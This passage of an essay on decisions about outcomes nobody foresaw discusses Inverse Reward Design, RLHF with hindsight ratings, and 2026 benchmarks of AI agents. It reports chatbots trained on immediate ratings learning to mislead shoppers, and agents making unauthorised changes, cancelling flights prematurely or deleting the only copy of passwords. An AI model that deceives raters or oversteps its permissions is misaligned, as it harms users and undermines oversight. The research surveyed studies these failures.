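Total regret is about 1,000 over 10,000 episodes and 100,000 over a million. The average per episode stays near 0.1 however long the experiment lasts, because the spacecraft cannot learn from the remaining episodes once it is destroyed. Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the program always returns home and that no state can trap it.

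The 2010 guarantee of Halpern and colleagues allows for environments with traps but doesn't protect the agent from them. Its benchmark is the reward a policy can secure whatever state it starts in. If one state gives no reward and the agent can never leave it, even the best policy earns nothing from there. The benchmark is then zero, and an agent that falls into the trap immediately still meets it.

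The cobra example also leaves out lasting damage. Its variables take new values in every round, so the extra snakes disappear as soon as the governor withdraws the bounty, whereas in the popular story they remain in the streets.

Experimenting is much less attractive when a mistake could be permanent. The Aitions needed a doubt of only about 0.083 to justify skipping one ritual if the worst result was one dark day. If they think a single missed ritual might end sunrises forever, skipping is worth nothing unless their doubt is correct. Its expected value is 1000q, so they should skip only if q is above 0.9. Patience no longer helps, because giving more weight to future days scales both sides of the comparison equally.

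The agent therefore has to allow for such a mistake before she has any feedback about it, using evidence that her own trials cannot supply. She can assign a very low v* to acts that seem likely to lead to permanent surprises, look for a reversible version of the act, or learn from agents who made the mistake elsewhere.

### Revising a commitment

Sometimes another agent decides what a learning agent will discover. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents who commit to a plan and later think of a possibility that would have changed it. The Center worries that early artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals before it has thought of much that could go wrong.

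An *updateless* agent chooses the plan that looks best from her starting point and keeps to it, even when something she observes later makes another act look better. This can help when others predict what she will do. The Center's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly, and he keeps going unless he foresees that she will never swerve, in which case he swerves. Alice scores 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash, so she plans never to swerve.

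It has not occurred to her that the opponent might be crazy and keep going whatever she plans. She thinks of this when she sees him keep going. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and drives on. An *open-minded* one asks what probability she should have given the new possibility at the start, and follows the best plan still available given that probability.

| Alice's response when he keeps going | Score against a normal opponent | Score against a crazy opponent |
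|---|---|---|
| Never swerves | 0 | −10 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 |

If she decides that the probability of a crazy opponent should have been p, never swerving is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should revise her plan if p is above 0.1.

But a normal opponent can foresee this too. He keeps going to make Alice think of crazy opponents, and she swerves. She scores −1 against someone who would have swerved if she had been certain to ignore the idea. The Center shows that no rule can both always choose the plan that is best by the agent's new probabilities and protect her from this kind of exploitation.

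She could revise her plans except when doing so would let others exploit her, but then she would crash into any opponent who really was crazy. The Center prefers that she revise and accept that others will sometimes exploit her. How often they can do so depends on the probability she gives to an idea she had never considered, and the Center leaves open how to set that probability. At 0.05, she would keep to her plan, and a normal opponent would gain nothing by not swerving. At 0.3, never swerving is worth −3, so she should swerve, even though her opponent may have kept going only to put the idea into her head.

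## Training AI systems on judgements of outcomes nobody foresaw

The spacecraft program's rewards were reliable, because reaching an unknown place revealed how good it was. People who build AI systems usually have to write the reward themselves or derive it from human ratings, and they can do this only for outcomes they have thought of. A system may therefore recognise an outcome but assign it a meaningless value. In these cases it is the designer who was unaware of the outcome, and the system has to work out which of its values are unreliable.

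### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early treatment of the problem. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on both, but she never thinks of lava. When the robot later comes across lava, the reward assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

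Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as the definition of it. They assume that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the environment she had in mind. Suppose a route's true value is the amount of each terrain on it multiplied by that terrain's true weight, all added up. The probability that she would write the reward w̃ if her true weights were w* is then

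$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*}\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where φ̃ lists the average amounts of each terrain that the robot covers when it follows w̃ in the original environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes's rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the weights she might have meant.

The original environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, and whatever weight the designer truly gives lava is multiplied by zero. She would have been equally likely to write this reward whether she dreaded lava or loved it. The robot therefore learns much about how she values dirt and grass, but its uncertainty about how she values lava doesn't change. If her tests had included lava and she had still left it unpenalised, that would have been evidence that she didn't mind it.

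### Averaging and planning for the worst

The robot still has to choose a route. In this invented example, reaching the target is worth 20 and each square of dirt is worth −1. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The robot considers three values for lava equally likely.

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
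| 8 | 24 | 11 |
| −1 (like dirt) | 15 | 11 |
| −10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 6 | 11 |

A robot that averages over the three values crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward gives the same plan as using the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty about lava makes no difference. They instead have the robot apply maximin to the candidate rewards, choosing the route with the best worst-case reward, and it goes round the lava.

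The break-even value of the lava square is −5. If lava would destroy the robot, the square's true value might be −100, but the cautious robot will avoid it as long as at least one candidate value is below −5. If the lowest candidate were −4, both rules would send the robot across.

Averaging fails in this example because the robot's guesses about lava are spread almost evenly around the value of dirt, when most things that could surprise a robot on the ground are probably worse for it than dirt. Worst-case planning compensates for this poor prior. If the robot's list had contained −100 in place of −10, lava's average value would have been −31 and averaging would also have led the robot to take the detour, so the example does not show that averaging is a mistake in itself.

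Choosing the route with the best worst-case score also has a weakness that expected value lacks, because the choice can depend on where each reward's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose route X scores 10 under one candidate reward and 4 under another, while route Y scores 3 and 5. The worst scores are 4 for X and 3 for Y, so the robot picks X. If each score is instead measured relative to Y's score under the same reward, Y scores 0 under both and X scores 7 and −1, so the robot picks Y. The average favours X by 3 either way. The robot therefore needs a sensible reference point. In a preliminary comparison of three reference points, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average score in the original environment to zero.

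A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim slightly differently, as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates. The two aims can lead to different choices. If the strange square might be worth −1 or 30, its worst case is no worse than dirt, so the worst-case planner crosses it, but a planner that only avoids variance stays away.

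### What the robot did, and what caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps, counting how often the robot drove onto lava. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, where the robot had a sensor for each kind of terrain, including lava, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that maximised the reward as written.

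In the next version, the robot had no lava sensor. It received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer set the reward in one of two ways. The first was to fit the reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot did about as well with this reward as in the simplest version. The second was to train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then attach the reward to the labels. Every robot did worse with these labels. The classifier had no label for unfamiliar squares, so it labelled each lava square as one of the three familiar types, sometimes as target. This removed most of the evidence that the lava was unfamiliar before the robot began to reason about the reward.

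The method also assumes that the candidates include something close to the designer's true reward. The experiments used grid maps with rewards that add up, so the results show little more than that the idea works in a favourable setting.

In the example, caution lowers the robot's reward when the red square is harmless. If the square is only painted dirt, the robot gets 11 by going round it instead of 15 by crossing. If the square is worth 8, the robot gets 11 instead of 24. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if nobody had mentioned gold. Suppose an unfamiliar square is worth −10 with probability p and is otherwise worth the same as dirt. Crossing is then worth 15 − 9p on average, so the detour is justified only if p is above about 0.44. If the bad result is −100, the detour is justified once p exceeds about 0.04. Worst-case planning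 ignores p, so a robot in a world full of harmless novelties would spend most of its time avoiding them.

They expect asking the designer to be the better answer. With the three equally likely values in the table, a robot that asks and gets a correct reply would cross when the square is worth 8 or −1 and go round when it is worth −10. That is worth (24 + 15 + 11)/3, or about 16.7 on average, compared with 15 for crossing without asking and 11 for always going round. The robot should ask if doing so lowers this average by less than about 1.7. Asking works for lava because the designer had merely failed to think of it and can value it as soon as somebody mentions it. It would help much less with an outcome she could not judge even after hearing about it.

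### Ratings given before the consequences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. One advantage is that the ratings cover outcomes that no designer has listed. But people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they can see its consequences.

Such a rating is partly a forecast. People forecast their own reactions badly enough when nobody is trying to influence them, as the dialysis patients and their healthy counterparts showed. Here the answer that a person is rating can also change the forecast. In outline, a rating in foresight measures

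$$\sum_o P_{\text{user}}(o \mid \text{conversation})\,V(o)$$

and a model can raise this sum by making good outcomes seem more probable, without making them so. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and she buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one persuades her that a set has 8K with probability 0.95. If getting what she needs is worth 1 and a useless purchase is worth −1, she expects 0.9 and gets −1. Training on her first impression favours the lie.

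In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which raters see a simulated outcome before giving their rating. The simulator predicts what an item will be like without access to the conversation, so the chatbot cannot change that prediction by being persuasive.

The researchers built artificial shops in which a customer chose among three items. The chatbot could see each item's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. A larger language model played the customers, rated the chatbots and simulated what happened after a purchase. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons as training data for each type of advice. They scored true value as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable item, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

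In the worst case, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value of its customers' choices was −0.71. When the simulated customers learned whether their purchase met their requirement before rating the chatbot, the trained chatbot had a rating of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be especially good, since using the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator still gave a true value of 0.12.

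Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on foresight and half used one trained on hindsight. Each person received a requirement, chose questions for the chatbot from a menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item was suitable and could return it, after which everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on foresight | Trained on hindsight |
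|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was much worse for them. Those first ratings alone would have given a training method almost no basis for favouring the honest one. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with prewritten replies and needs assigned to the participants, but real people still made the error that the simulations predicted.

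### When the simulator leaves out the same thing

The shoppers knew from the start that they needed 8K resolution, but they misjudged the probability of getting it. The experiment therefore shows that hindsight corrects misplaced confidence about a listed outcome, not that it reveals outcomes nobody has listed.

Liang and colleagues describe a case in which their method failed because hindsight was incomplete. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the racks on option C are unspecified. The chatbot trained on hindsight tells her that only A qualifies. She buys it, and it does have adjustable racks. In the simulated outcome she learns only about the item she bought, so she never finds out that she could have saved $180. Training had discouraged the chatbot from making false claims about the purchase,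 but not from leaving out information about the alternatives.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator are relatively harmless because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting what it says. This is right about how the chatbot describes an item, but the mistakes can still affect which item it recommends. Suppose the simulator values heater A at 1 and heater B at 0.8, but doesn't model a fault that makes A worth −1 with probability p. A's true expected value is 1 − 2p, which is below B's once p exceeds 0.1. Training will still favour recommending A, and raters who see the simulated results will agree.

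Simulating further ahead does not solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, cutting off the rest changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the error from stopping early is at most about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof assumes that nothing is missing before the stopping point, so Freon would still pass a century-long simulation of refrigerators that left out the ozone layer.

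Real consequences can reveal what a simulator omits, but only if they appear before the rating. That may take a week for a dishwasher, but it took more than forty years for a gas that destroys ozone. By then, people had repeatedly made the decisions that the feedback could have informed.

### Whether current agents notice the problem

Language models now act as agents that send emails, edit calendars and delete files. If their training hasn't settled how good or bad a result would be, they could hold back, as Hadfield-Menell's robot does, or ask. Several groups tested this in 2026.

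*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and recorded every change that the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but there are two with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask a question when a request was ambiguous, but the models acted anyway in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks. The rate was 10.6 per cent when the items were largely unconnected and 76.1 per cent when the ambiguity was buried in a thread or a recurring series, which suggests that the models often failed to notice it. On the unambiguous tasks, the models made an unauthorised change in 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. These figures include trivial breaches of permission, so they are not rates of harm.

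An agent also has to judge when a question is worth asking. Suppose that deleting the right file has a value of 1, that asking first subtracts 0.1, and that the user always answers correctly. If deleting the wrong file has a value of −20, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.005. If the user can restore the file from a bin, so that a mistake has a value of only −0.5, the agent should ask only when that chance is above about 0.07. An agent with a poor idea of the file's value can therefore use whether the deletion is reversible as a guide to whether to ask.

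Models respond to this difference, though unevenly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of situations meant to differ in only one respect. Making the proposed action irreversible lowered the rate at which models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. More than half of these pairs also differed in some other way, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little.

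When the models had to carry out the tasks themselves, all of them stopped to ask less often than they had said they would when judging the same situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. So a model's stated caution is a poor guide to its conduct. The two tests differed in several respects, including whether the model saw a proposed action, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop.

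Other evidence suggests that noticing a problem isn't enough. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair containing a reason to stop.

The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74 per cent of failures occurred after the model had received the relevant information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models were no more likely to hold back when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report. Language models generated the tasks and helped grade them, although human reviewers judged at least 94 per cent of a sample to be well designed.

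The 74 per cent doesn't prove that the models knew better, because a model can have information on the screen without understanding it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such knowledge more directly, by estimating what models believed and valued as they moved around simple grid worlds. It found that the models often represented the relevant facts and values more reliably than they acted on them. If this holds outside grid worlds, some failures to hold back need a remedy other than teaching the model more about consequences.

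Models vary widely in how readily they ask questions. On deliberately incomplete office tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's partway through the task. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol carried on acting in 81.3, 36.7 and 94.6 per cent of its responses in three simulated environments. It could still see its earlier actions, so some of those responses may have been sensible guesses about the goal.

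### Rules for what nobody has listed

Models do much better when someone states the boundary. Pochampally found that three models followed explicit written rules with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared identical programming tasks with and without a paragraph setting out what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. In one task, the agent was asked to tidy a folder and deleted the only copy of some passwords.

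This is encouraging for foreseen dangers, but a designer can write "do not delete the passwords" only if she has already thought of the passwords. The engineer could have kept her robot out of the lava just as easily if she had thought of lava.

A general requirement to ask before continuing doesn't depend on such a list. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which works this way, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products. The gap remained when the same language model ran inside both kinds of software. The products differ in other ways, and a user who must approve every step loses much of the benefit of having an agent. Still, like a rule triggered by a chemical's persistence, the requirement can stop a harmful action even if nobody has named the harm.

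These rates do not measure how often agents cause trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations likely to cause it. *SNARE* (2026), for example, found overstepping in about one in five harmless programming tasks, but it designed its scenarios to provoke overstepping. More fundamentally, the tests cover only mistakes that somebody foresaw, because a researcher must think of a mistake before marking an action as one. The results show how models handle outcomes that their users failed to mention, but they are only indirect evidence about outcomes that nobody has conceived.

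The person an agent asks for permission may not foresee the consequence either. When Pochampally answered the agents' simple requests for permission with a plain yes, the agents went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. A user who approves a deletion without realising that the file is the only copy is judging in foresight, as the shoppers did when they rated the dishonest chatbot 3.74 out of 5.
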